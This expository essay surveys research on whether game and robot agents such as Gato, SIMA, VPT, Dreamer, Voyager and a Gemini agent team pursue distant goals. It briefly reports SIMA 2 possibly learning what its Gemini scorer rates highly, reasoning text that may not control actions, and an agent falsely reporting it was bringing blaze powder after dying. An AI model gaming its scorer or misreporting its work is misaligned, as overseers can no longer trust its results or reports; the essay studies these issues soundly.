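All of Gato's stacking data for the robot arm showed a red block going onto a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a new network trained on the same task. But the new network consistently moved towards the blue block, and sometimes put it on the green one without making a stable stack. It had learned what to do but lacked the dexterity to do it, so Gato's advantage was mostly in handling blocks.

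The comparison of Gato to a games console is too harsh because, unlike the games stored on a console, Gato's earlier training can make the next task easier to learn through fine-tuning. The comparison is more accurate without fine-tuning. In early tests on new environments, showing Gato a demonstration did not significantly improve its performance. This may have been because its context held only 1,024 tokens, sometimes just a few moments of play.

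DeepMind's later work relied on more than a fixed set of recordings. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot agent that trained on 240 tasks, learned 13 more by fine-tuning, and generated new data for its next round of training. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) reused Gato's architecture to predict the results of actions and gave those predictions to a planner. To address compounding error in LDM-v0, Kulak recorded the specialists throughout their training, including their mistakes, and then labelled every situation with the action the fully trained specialist would have taken.

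### SIMA 1

SIMA 1 received its task in words, whereas Gato had to work it out from a demonstration. Abi Raad and colleagues recorded people playing commercial games and using research environments. Sometimes one player told another what to do, and sometimes annotators added instructions afterwards. The agent saw the screen and the instruction and produced keyboard and mouse actions. Most instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out, which left little time for errors to compound.

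The team evaluated the agent on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. On average, it did 67% better than specialists trained on one environment each, and it was significantly better in all seven. The team also trained versions of the agent on all but one environment and tested each on the one left out. These versions almost always beat an agent without language, and in some environments they matched the specialist. They could walk down a hill or grab an object of a given colour in a game they had never played. It helped with grabbing that most games use the left mouse button for it.

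Some of the vision components had already been trained on images from the held-out games other than *Goat Simulator 3*. In that game, the agent still did about as well as the specialist. The specialist was better at actions peculiar to the game, while the agent was better at skills that many games share. This is transfer, but it looks more like the use of many common skills than a general method for working out an unfamiliar game.

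To find out how much SIMA's performance depended on its instructions, the team trained another agent without any. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, this agent succeeded 11% of the time, SIMA 34%, and experienced human players 60%. The judges counted a task as failed if the player did something irrelevant first. So doing what players usually do in a scene could account for at most about a third of SIMA's successes there, and the rest required the instructions.

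This is good evidence that an agent can act competently on a given goal in short tasks. It is weaker evidence of goal pursuit, because ten seconds is rarely long enough for an agent to fail at one plan and try another. SIMA 2 later added reinforcement learning. VPT, an agent that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing, also added it for longer goals.

### What a good copy has to contain

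There is a serious argument that copying demonstrations must eventually produce goal pursuit. Suppose two people stand at the same table holding identical cups, and one is going to the sink while the other is going to the windowsill. Predicting their next steps requires knowing where each is going, either from an instruction or from what they did earlier. If the recordings also contain enough different obstacles, the easiest way to predict the detours may be to work out a route to the destination. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also applies to any agent competent enough at long goals, however it learned.

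The argument's weakness is that the loss can be very low long before the copy is that good. Suppose a recording has 200 steps. On 196 of them the demonstrator just continues the current movement, and on the other four the demonstrator chooses between two routes. A copy that predicts the 196 perfectly and guesses at the four has an average loss of only 0.014, but it makes all four choices correctly one time in sixteen. Training still pushes the copy to improve, but the remaining reduction in loss is small and easily obscured by differences in how individual players act. Consistent with this, Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, how well their agents predicted held-out human actions was at best weakly related to how well they performed.

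If an agent trained to copy demonstrations does learn to track goals, they are the goals of whoever it is copying at the moment. It could still acquire a goal that nobody gives it if all the demonstrators shared one. For example, people who carry cups around a kitchen also tend to close the cupboard doors, whatever their instructions, and a robot trained to copy them would probably do the same. To show that this was more than a habit, the robot would have to encounter a jammed door and try to free it.

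### The same robot, trained both ways

A fairer comparison starts with one agent and trains it further by either imitation or reward. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) did this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The tests used pick-and-place tasks and varied the visual scene, the meaning of the instruction and the execution conditions. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training with similar results and lists the 2025 paper's averages, which are shown below.

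| Further training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78% | 55% |
| Reward | 94% | 75% |

Agents trained with reward outperformed those trained by imitation by 16 percentage points in familiar conditions and 20 in unfamiliar ones. From familiar to unfamiliar conditions, performance fell by 19 points with reward and 23 with imitation. Most of the advantage of reward therefore came from greater competence in both conditions, and a small part came from better generalisation.

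Some of that competence is likely to be recovery from mistakes. An agent that practises makes mistakes and learns from what follows, whereas one that copies sees mainly other people's successes. *OGPO* (2026), which aims to make robot policies recoverable, still describes training on expert demonstrations as a dominant way to adapt them. *LEAF* (2026) examines whether robots notice and fix their own failures. It trained its imitation baselines on 511 successful demonstrations, averaging about 45 seconds each, so they had little chance to learn what to do after a failure. But DAgger also teaches recovery, without any reward, so comparing reward training with copying from fixed recordings can't show whether the benefit came from the reward or from the practice.

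Reward is a more likely source of new strategies than copying, because it can reinforce an action that no demonstrator took. But an agent that copies can still outperform its demonstrator, as Gato did after fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 episodes of an expert stacking objects. Reward also works badly when the agent seldom succeeds. *SEAgent* (2025) first used reinforcement learning to train one agent across several computer programs, but that agent did worse than specialists. The paper then trained a specialist for each program the same way, had one agent copy the specialists' successes, and trained that agent further by reinforcement learning. The resulting agent beat both the first generalist and the specialists as a group.

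None of these comparisons tested whether reward changes what the agent aims at. Both kinds of robot receive an instruction, and the success rate measures only whether they carried it out. But the two training methods should produce different behavior. Copying can pass on anything the demonstrators did consistently, including actions that would earn no reward, while reward strengthens whatever regularly came before success. If the demonstrators always closed cupboard doors that were never in the way, the cloned robot should close them too, and a robot trained from scratch on reward should leave them open.

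## Does Minecraft show pursuit of distant goals?

Most tasks for SIMA 1 and the XLand agents lasted two minutes or less, which is too short to show whether an agent can pursue a distant goal. In Minecraft, an experienced player who starts with nothing needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. Several trained agents have found one, but all of them had help with the intermediate steps from rewards, recordings or a list of instructions. The more of the plan an agent worked out itself, the stronger the evidence that it can pursue distant goals.

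### From wood to diamond

Minecraft is a game of one-metre blocks that players can break, collect and place. It has a final enemy, the Ender Dragon, but players don't have to fight it, and many prefer to build. Each new game has a different, practically endless world, so an agent can't memorise a route. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) chose Minecraft for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* partly because players have put a huge amount of video of the game online.

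The diamond task is long because a player needs each tool to get the material for the next. The player hits trees to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks and a crafting table. At the table the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can break stone. The player uses the stone to make a better pickaxe that can break iron ore and a furnace that smelts the ore into ingots. Three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamonds found deep underground.

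Baker and colleagues counted the actions skilled players took to complete the early steps. The median was about 970 for a crafting table, 1,390 for wooden tools and 2,790 for stone tools. An agent acting at random would almost never get even one log, because even when it already faces a tree, it has to attack for 60 actions in a row. If it attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18.

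### Reward for every item

The MineRL diamond competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 gave researchers recordings of human play and a standard reward. An agent earned reward the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. Baker and colleagues report that before VPT, the best agents found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts, always with simplified controls.

Rewarding each item gives the agent something to learn from, since an agent rewarded only for a diamond would almost never earn any reward. But the twelve rewards along the route also amount to a plan that people wrote. At each point the agent needs to learn only how to get the next item, so it may treat the diamond as just the twelfth item rather than as a goal that the earlier items serve.

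Much of what people do in Minecraft has no such checklist. In BASALT, a contest that began in 2021, agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build an animal pen, and build a house in the style of a village. It is hard to write a program that recognises a good waterfall, so people judged the attempts by comparing recordings. Entrants could still train their agents on human demonstrations, so even without a programmed reward, an agent that laid a floor, then walls, then a roof might have copied that order from people.

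### VPT

OpenAI's VPT used both kinds of help. Baker and colleagues gathered about 270,000 hours of online Minecraft video and kept the cleanest 70,000. The videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the team paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network got 91% of key presses right. The team then used it to label the online videos and trained an agent to copy the labelled actions.

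By copying alone, the agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it got no further along the chain. After further training to copy people building houses, it got as far as stone tools. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an agent that had copied extra videos of the early game. This training ran for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes and rewarded the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

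| Obtained within ten minutes | VPT after reinforcement learning | Human players with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent needed both sources of help. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward, even though every item on the list carried one. The original copying agent, trained with reinforcement learning but without the extra early-game videos, got as far as iron ore and furnaces but never smelted an ingot. Baker and colleagues think this was because the agent was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had everything it needed. An agent that worked backwards from the iron pickaxe would have had a reason to use the furnace, if it had learned what furnaces do.

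Training also penalized the agent for moving too far from the copying agent's action probabilities. Without this penalty, the agent never got past crafting tables. While learning to chop wood, it probably lost the copied skills it needed for later steps, before it could earn reward with them. The trained agent's behavior looks like a collection of human skills that reward strengthened one after another.

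VPT has no goal input, so nobody can ask it for a diamond. If it does pursue diamonds, the goal is in its weights, which would make it intrinsic in the sense used here. But in an ordinary game, an agent that had only learned a chain of habits ending in a diamond would look the same.

### How far ahead DreamerV3 looks

In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to find diamonds without any human recordings. They gave it +1 for each of the twelve items, plus a small reward or penalty for gaining or losing health. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs, while none of the rival algorithms found any. Scientific American (2025) reported that the agent needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first.

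By the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes of up to 30 minutes. We can't compare this directly with VPT's 20%, because DreamerV3 had easier controls, with single actions for crafting and quicker block-breaking, but had to discover everything for itself.

Its training objective shows how little the diamond mattered at the start of an episode. DreamerV3 learns to maximise

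R_t = Σ_k γ^k r_{t+k}, with γ = 0.997

where each step lasts a twentieth of a second. A reward ten seconds away counts for 0.55 of its full value, and one a minute away for 0.03. A diamond 20 minutes away counts for 0.997^24,000, or about 5 × 10^−32. So the diamond gave the agent practically no reason to chop its first tree. The reward for planks, a few seconds later, gave it plenty.

The agent could still have learned to aim for diamonds, but training didn't favour such a distant goal. DreamerV3 also had little need to remember a plan, because one of its inputs showed which items it had already obtained. It doesn't search through possible futures when it acts. During training, it uses its world model to simulate about 15 steps at a time, which is less than a second of play, and a second network estimates the value of everything after that.

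DreamerV3 had to learn some steps that earned no reward. Only the first iron ingot earns a reward, but an iron pickaxe takes three, and only the first block of stone earns a reward, but a furnace takes eight. Without a person pointing out the steps, the agent had to learn to keep collecting materials that no longer earned anything because it needed them to make a later item. That is pursuit of a later outcome, but only from one item to the next, not all the way from a tree to a diamond.

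### Dreamer 4 and its list

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of the play that OpenAI had paid for. Dreamer 4 first learned to copy the players, then practised inside a world model learned from the same recordings, never in the game itself. The world model is good enough that human players could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. Dreamer 4 uses the game's ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

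In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. The same agent without practice in the world model never found a diamond. But Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of 25 instructions in the tests, so it didn't have to work out the steps itself. The instructions used the labels of 20 tasks it had been trained on, such as "mine log" and "craft stick". The list started with ten logs and included the right number of planks, sticks and ingots. It also included making a new crafting table at three points where a player might have walked back to the old one.

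The agent depended on this list partly because its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds. By the time it reached the iron ore, the trees were no longer in its memory. The information it needed to continue the 20-minute plan had to come from the list, its inventory and the world on its screen.

Hafner and colleagues also trained agents without task labels. The table compares two agents that started from the same kind of world model and learned only by copying players.

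| Item | Without task labels | With labels and the list |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The list made little difference to getting the first log, but it made an iron pickaxe about 170 times as common. An agent can therefore get through the first few minutes by copying human habits, but after that it needs someone to tell it what to do next. This isn't quite a test of whether the agent can plan, because nobody told the unlabelled agent to aim for a diamond, and the people it copied did many other things. A fairer test would give Dreamer 4 the single instruction "mine diamond" from the start. In its training data, that label would mostly have appeared when players already had an iron pickaxe, so the agent would have to work out for itself that it first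 needed wood.

The last part of the task hints at how Dreamer 4 might do with less guidance. Once it has an iron pickaxe, after about 13 minutes on average, the only remaining instruction is "mine diamond", and it has to decide where to dig. It found a diamond in only about 2% of the episodes in which it had made the pickaxe, although it usually had more than 40 minutes left. VPT and the human players each succeeded in about 25%. VPT had practised in the real game, so it may simply have been better at mining. Still, Dreamer 4 did worst on the longest stretch without a new instruction, and Hafner and colleagues suggest future work on discovering subgoals automatically.

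### Craftax

Minecraft runs slowly, which makes experiments expensive. Craftax is a much simpler game with similar chains of gathering and crafting, and it runs on the same chips that train the agent. Its project page, *The Craftax Benchmark*, lists 65 achievements at four levels of difficulty, and agents earn reward the first time they unlock each one. *Craftax* (2024) reports that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes on an easier version called Craftax-Classic.

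An agent can score well on such averages and still fail at the most distant goal. Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, so an agent that always unlocked 20 of them but never found a diamond would score 91%. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a similar PPO agent. After 10 billion steps of training, it unlocked almost every achievement in each episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of them. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* introduces an agent that earned 70% of the reward after only a million steps, compared with 65% for human players and 53% for DreamerV3. This agent learned faster, but its score also combines all the achievements, so it doesn't show how often the agent found a diamond.

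The full game is much harder. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a small network with memory by PPO for 20 billion steps, with no demonstrations and no world model to practise in. The agent earned 71% of the maximum return. It learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth dungeon level, the fire realm. So an agent can complete a long chain of tasks without a built-in planner if it has enough practice and earns reward along the way. The game's designers chose which events earn reward, but the agent had to find out how to bring them about and in what order.

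Some agents get by without the designers' rewards. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), an agent learned to seek empowerment, roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes from where it is. In one Craftax-Classic episode, it first collected wood, built a crafting table and made a sword. From that point, its various skills led to a pickaxe, a furnace, a planted sapling, a defeated enemy and other results. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these. This resembles Turner's argument that some steps help with many goals, except that here the researchers rewarded the agent for keeping its options open. They also measured outcomes by the agent's inventory, which steers it towards collecting and crafting. The example comes from a single training run. (Researchers tested another method of exploring without external reward in Craftax in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026).)

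### Starting with the pickaxe

Suppose DreamerV3 began an episode with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. An agent seeking a diamond would start digging. But DreamerV3 would still earn +1 each for logs, planks and sticks, and it could get them much sooner than a diamond, so chopping wood first would be the right choice under its reward. The test therefore couldn't show whether it chopped wood out of habit.

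The researchers would first have to remove the intermediate rewards. If they removed them from the start of training, they would only show that agents don't find diamonds by luck. They could instead take an agent that already finds diamonds and continue training it with reward for the diamond alone. They would also have to raise the discount factor γ, because at 0.997 the diamond would be worth almost nothing to an agent at its first tree. At 0.9999, a diamond 20 minutes away keeps about 9% of its value. In ordinary worlds the agent would still need every step of the chain, so it would earn the same reward whether it was following habits or pursuing the diamond. To distinguish the two, the researchers would then give it the iron pickaxe it needs to mine diamonds. If it still went to the nearest tree and made a wooden pickaxe, it would be following a routine rather than pursuing the diamond.

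A different test would be to change a recipe, for example so that the iron pickaxe needs a block of clay in place of one stick, and show the new recipe in the game's recipe book. An agent following a routine would keep laying out the old ingredients, while one working back from the goal of getting a diamond would go and find clay. But agents trained with fixed recipes have never had a reason to look at the book, so they might fail only because they don't know the new recipe. Allowing several attempts would be fairer. DeepMind did this with AdA, which learned to cope with changing rules, though only in trials of 40 seconds or less.

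Researchers could block the usual route to wood by removing every tree near the starting point and leaving a village with wooden houses. An agent that seeks wood because it needs it for a later step should take a house apart. Some games already start in a desert, which is a milder version of this obstacle, so researchers could also learn something by sorting old episodes by distance to the nearest tree.

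The results above for VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 come from games with the usual recipes and no deliberately blocked routes. Among these results, the comparison with and without task labels is the closest to a test of this kind, and it is evidence against pursuit of the distant goal.

### The Ender Dragon

In two projects from 2026, the agent had to work out more of the steps itself. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* presents a model trained on internet video that can achieve a range of goals it first encounters in testing, including goals unlike those in its training. The tests cover building, combat and the use of mechanisms. The model comes much closer than Dreamer 4, with its 20 labels, to being able to achieve whatever goal it is given, though for this section's question the range of goals matters less than how distant they are.

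The other project's goal, killing the Ender Dragon, was far more distant than obtaining a diamond. Jeff Clune, one of VPT's makers, told Scientific American in 2025 that it would be an even bigger target for AI. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported that four AI agents had done it. Each agent was a copy of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and controlled one player by writing programs. The researchers gave the team the single goal of defeating the dragon, without roles, a list of steps or rewards for intermediate items. Earlier language-model agents, such as Voyager, had relied on planners, curricula or skill libraries made for the game.

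The team had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the dragon's dimension after about 13.5 hours. It took 13 more hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon, and the team killed the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after the start. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, an average of once every 2.7 minutes.

This is the best evidence from Minecraft that AI agents can pursue a distant goal. It is a single run on the Easy setting, and the agents acted through a software library instead of a mouse and keyboard. They may also have had the plan in advance, because the web text used to train the model probably included many guides to beating Minecraft. A run with altered recipes would show how much the agents depended on remembering the standard route. But the agents died 605 times, and no guide could cover what to do after each death. They had to recover lost items, repair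 failed programs and return to the same goal, and they kept doing so for more than a day.

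## Where does the goal sit when a language model drives the agent?

The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon got their goal from a single paragraph of text. Any goal VPT might have is in its weights, but an agent built on a language model also has prompts, notes and stored programs. Researchers can read and edit most of these, so they can change one part at a time and see what the system then pursues.

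### Five parts

Suppose a household robot runs on a language model, and its owner types "keep the kitchen in order". A task setter picks a first task, such as dealing with the cup on the table. A planner works out the steps, and a controller turns each step into movements of the wheels and arm. A judge checks whether the cup has reached the sink. If it has, the plan goes into a skill library for next time. One network can do several of these jobs, and people can take over any of them.

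*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that keeps these jobs mostly separate. Its planner writes short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that can make a Minecraft character walk, dig, craft or fight. The table compares this agent with two DeepMind systems.

| Part | Voyager | SIMA 2, learning from its own play | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | A sentence in a prompt | A prompt to the task setter | One paragraph of instructions |
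| Task setter | GPT-4 | A separate Gemini model | The players, by chat |
| Planner | GPT-4, writing programs | SIMA 2, reasoning in text | Each player, writing programs |
| Skill library | Stored programs | None; skills go into the weights | Helper functions and shared notes |
| Controller | Mineflayer | SIMA 2, with keyboard and mouse | Mineflayer |
| Judge | A second GPT-4 prompt | A separate Gemini model | The players |

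### Voyager

Let G be the overall goal, s the current state of the game, D the record of completed and failed tasks, and L the skill library. One cycle of Voyager goes

x = T(G, s, D),  c = W(x, s, L),  v = J(x, s′)

The task setter proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The program writer retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library and writes a new one. After the new program has run, the judge compares the resulting state with the task. If the judge's verdict is success, the program is added to the library. Otherwise, the program writer tries again using the judge's criticism and any error messages. After four failed rounds, the software gets a different task from the task setter.

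In Voyager, a Minecraft agent driven by GPT-4, the overall goal is "discovering as many diverse things as possible", and only the task setter receives it. The program writer needs the current task, such as making a shovel, but not the reason for it. GPT-4 starts each call afresh, so the software has to put the goal into the task setter's prompt every time. Voyager keeps trying after a failure because the software runs a loop, with a limit of four rounds. Nobody trained GPT-4 to persist at Minecraft, and its weights never changed during the experiment.

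In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as comparable language-model agents. It made iron tools in all three of its runs and diamond tools in one. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the agent.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of GPT-4's choices | 93% fewer items |
| No judge | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | About 82% fewer items |
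| No skill library | Progress levelled off, with no diamond tools in three runs |

A drop of 93% leaves about four of the 63 items, but it doesn't show that the task setter contains the goal. Wang and colleagues explain the drop by the order of the tasks, since some are too hard for a player who hasn't done the earlier ones. GPT-4 could suggest collecting sand and cactus to a player in a desert, and leave iron for later. A system told to "make a diamond pickaxe" with an empty inventory may pursue that task as well as it can and still find no new items. With random tasks, no part of Voyager had the goal of discovering diverse things, but the rest of the system still had a task to pursue in every cycle. The ablation shows that the task setter contributes a great deal to success at G, but not what the system was trying to do without G.

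Changing the goal is more informative. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. GPT-4 broke each request into subgoals, which replaced the usual curriculum. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, three for each item, and the average for each item was between 18 and 21 rounds. Without its skill library, it succeeded in 11 attempts, and the averages rose to between 26 and 36 rounds. AutoGPT, which also used GPT-4 to split goals into subgoals, failed every time. When Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library, it succeeded four times.

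So the library passed skills from one agent to another, and it helped with goals that the first agent hadn't had when it wrote the programs. The agent pursued the goal it was given, and that goal could also come from people. Voyager couldn't see, so for a house and a portal, people either criticised its work or divided the building into steps. A person then chose the goal and the order of the tasks, and the rest of Voyager worked much as before.

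But the sentence in G doesn't determine everything Voyager pursues. *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out that the rest of the task setter's prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond, which makes the exploration less self-directed than it looks. GPT-4 also adds its own goals. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and the system then spent its rounds of programming on that task. The idea came from the model's mistaken knowledge, since the instruction to discover diverse things doesn't mention copper swords.

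### Training SIMA 2 to act

With Mineflayer, Voyager doesn't have to see the game or work its controls. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius of NYU calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" and says that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games hadn't succeeded. SIMA 2 plays this way. It receives video frames and an instruction, and writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write reasoning for itself or talk to the user.

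DeepMind started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and trained it in three ways. As with SIMA 1, most of the data came from people playing games, with instructions given live or descriptions added afterwards. The team cut the recordings into short spans with one instruction each, and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data so the model wouldn't forget how to reason and converse.

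Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so the team had a larger model, Gemini Pro, add it. Guided by a relatively small set of good examples, Gemini Pro wrote thoughts and dialogue that fitted what the player could see and did next. It therefore wrote a thought such as "I need wood, so I'll go to that tree" after the player had already walked to the tree, although SIMA 2 learned to write the thought before acting. This matters for where the goal sits because an agent can learn to produce plausible commentary that doesn't control what it does.

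The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. People suggested most of the tasks after exploring from random starting points, and the team dropped any that a person couldn't finish in time. Some tasks gave extra rewards for following instructions closely. None of the tasks came from the games reserved for testing.

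One example suggests that the written reasoning affects what the agent does. When a user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. A stronger test would be to change the sentence to "the blue house" before the agent acts. If it then went to the blue house, the text would be controlling its actions, but if it still went to the red one, the decision would have come from elsewhere in the network.

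### What the training added

Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, although the team had put considerable effort into the prompts. Both models could read the instructions and presumably knew that an axe cuts down trees, but they could not reliably turn this into the right key presses.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to experienced players who had the same time limits. It did worst at combat, where hunting a deer can become a chase that requires split-second decisions. In games it had never trained on, it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

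The team tried each kind of task from 15 starting configurations, so that doesn't mean it succeeded half the time. For a rough comparison, the team also tested people who played other video games but had never played these. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and about 32% of 25 tasks in ASKA, the Viking game. *SIMA 2* warns against reading much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agents failed by exploring badly. SIMA 2 also had Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft, which is widely discussed online. ASKA is the fairer test because it was only released to the public in June 2024. SIMA 2's gain over SIMA 1 there was also more than ten points.

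SIMA 2, a Gemini model trained on human play, did much better than both SIMA 1, which learned from human play without a general language model, and Gemini models without gameplay training. We can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from combining the two, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and an extra training game. But knowledge from text seems to have become useful in these games only once the network had learned to act in them.

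The training had a cost. The table gives the fall in score on three tests, as a share of the base model's score.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 25.5% | 15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 16.3% | 19.5% |

The team calls these losses minor, but that understates the loss in mathematics after the first stage. In Voyager, replacing the controller doesn't change the planner, but in SIMA 2 the same weights do both jobs, so training the agent to act also changes how it reasons. This makes it harder to locate a goal in SIMA 2 by swapping parts.

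### A larger model gives the instructions

The team could still add another planner above SIMA 2. In one setup, Gemini Pro watched the recent video every few steps and sent SIMA 2 an instruction in words. It also wrote a summary to be included in its next call, so it could keep information from before the video it could see. The combined agent built a campfire from a diagram of the steps, explaining its actions as it went.

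In one demonstration, a user told the combined agent to do the opposite of every later instruction. It then went left when told to go right, and closed the inventory when told to keep it open. On its own, SIMA 2 generally follows the current instruction and makes less use of earlier ones.

The agent appeared to resist every instruction because of a sentence from a few minutes earlier, which was still in Gemini Pro's video history and summary. An observer who missed that sentence might suspect a goal hidden in the agent's weights. SIMA 2 itself probably followed its instructions throughout, since the instruction it received from Gemini Pro would have been to go left. Whether the system follows its goal input therefore depends on whether we mean the instructions given to Gemini Pro or those it passes to SIMA 2. Deleting the earlier sentence from Gemini Pro's video history and summary would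 show whether anything else sustained the behaviour.

People have also served as the planner. The team got SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, an adventure game it had never trained on, by giving it one instruction at a time. SIMA 2 worked out from the on-screen text that it had to hold the mouse button to suck up the gunk, but the people instructing it, rather than SIMA 2, kept track of the story.

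### Gemini as teacher and examiner

In the self-improvement experiments, one Gemini model set SIMA 2's tasks and another scored its attempts. The task setter looked at the game and proposed something that SIMA 2 could probably do from there. The scorer watched a video of the attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts and tried again.

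The team first measured improvement on a fixed set of ASKA tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 points on every task, and its average exceeded that of people with hours of practice at the game. However, the same Gemini scorer produced both the training signal and these results, so some of the gain may come from learning what the scorer rates highly rather than from getting better at the tasks.

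A second experiment is less open to this objection. The team asked the task setter to focus on skills needed to progress through ASKA, and showed it where SIMA 2 was weak. SIMA 2 had particular trouble with ASKA's crafting menu, and the task setter had it practice using the menu until it improved. People then gave the improved agent instructions through the early game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

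A prompt about progressing through the game determined which tasks SIMA 2 practised, and the practice changed its weights, so the prompt still has effects after someone deletes it. SIMA 2 kept at least a set of skills. It might also have kept a tendency to gather and craft when nobody asked, particularly since the scorer was instructed to reward it for avoiding unnecessary actions, and the only necessary actions were those the task setter had chosen. A simple way to check would be to give the original and the improved agent a blank instruction in ASKA.

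### Generated worlds

The team ran the same loop in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a text prompt. SIMA 2 trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The tasks were mainly navigation, and Gemini again scored them, but the test scenes looked very different from the training scenes.

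Unlike an ordinary game, a generated world might change to suit the agent's goal. If the world model were given the agent's goal of finding a mushroom, it might produce one wherever the agent went, and the agent would appear better at finding things than it was. According to Google, quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. However, a user can change the scene with further prompts while the simulation runs.

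Genie 4, which Hadsell and colleagues announced in October 2026, lets Gemini models steer the simulation. This should make it easier to produce varied obstacles for training. It also means a developer could use Gemini to choose the task, shape the world, control the agent and judge the result. To find out what the agent contributes, the developer would have to withhold the instruction from the model that steers the world.

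### Notes for a long game

A language model that plays for hours has to keep its goal after the start of the game has dropped out of its context. SIMA 2 has a short memory because it must respond quickly, and *SIMA 2* lists very long tasks among its remaining difficulties. By 2025, language models were playing whole Game Boy games, with Claude and Gemini each playing Pokémon on public livestreams. DeepMind has since turned to EVE Online, a space game whose shared world carries on when a player leaves. It is using the game to study persistent memory, long-horizon planning and the limits of agents that must respond quickly, according to Scarr (2026) in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*.

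The dragon hunt shows how text can keep agents working toward a distant goal through many short programs, half of which finished within 33.5 seconds. Agents compressed their context when it grew too long, and were instructed to save unfinished work and next steps to memory first. They could also read their teammates' saved notes. Nineteen minutes into the game, one agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four agents eventually included a fix in their programs, 655 in total.

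The agents set their own tasks. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour, another replied with a different plan, and they soon settled into roles. They also checked whether their teammates had succeeded. A second after burning to death, one agent reported that it was bringing back twelve blaze powder, and a teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

Prior knowledge probably helped the agents less in the final fight than a player with a guide would expect. They reached the dragon after about 13 hours, but no agent pointed out that the crystals were healing it until eight hours later. Destroying the crystals first is standard advice. If the model's training data included this advice, the agents did not use it in their plan until they had seen the dragon recover many times.

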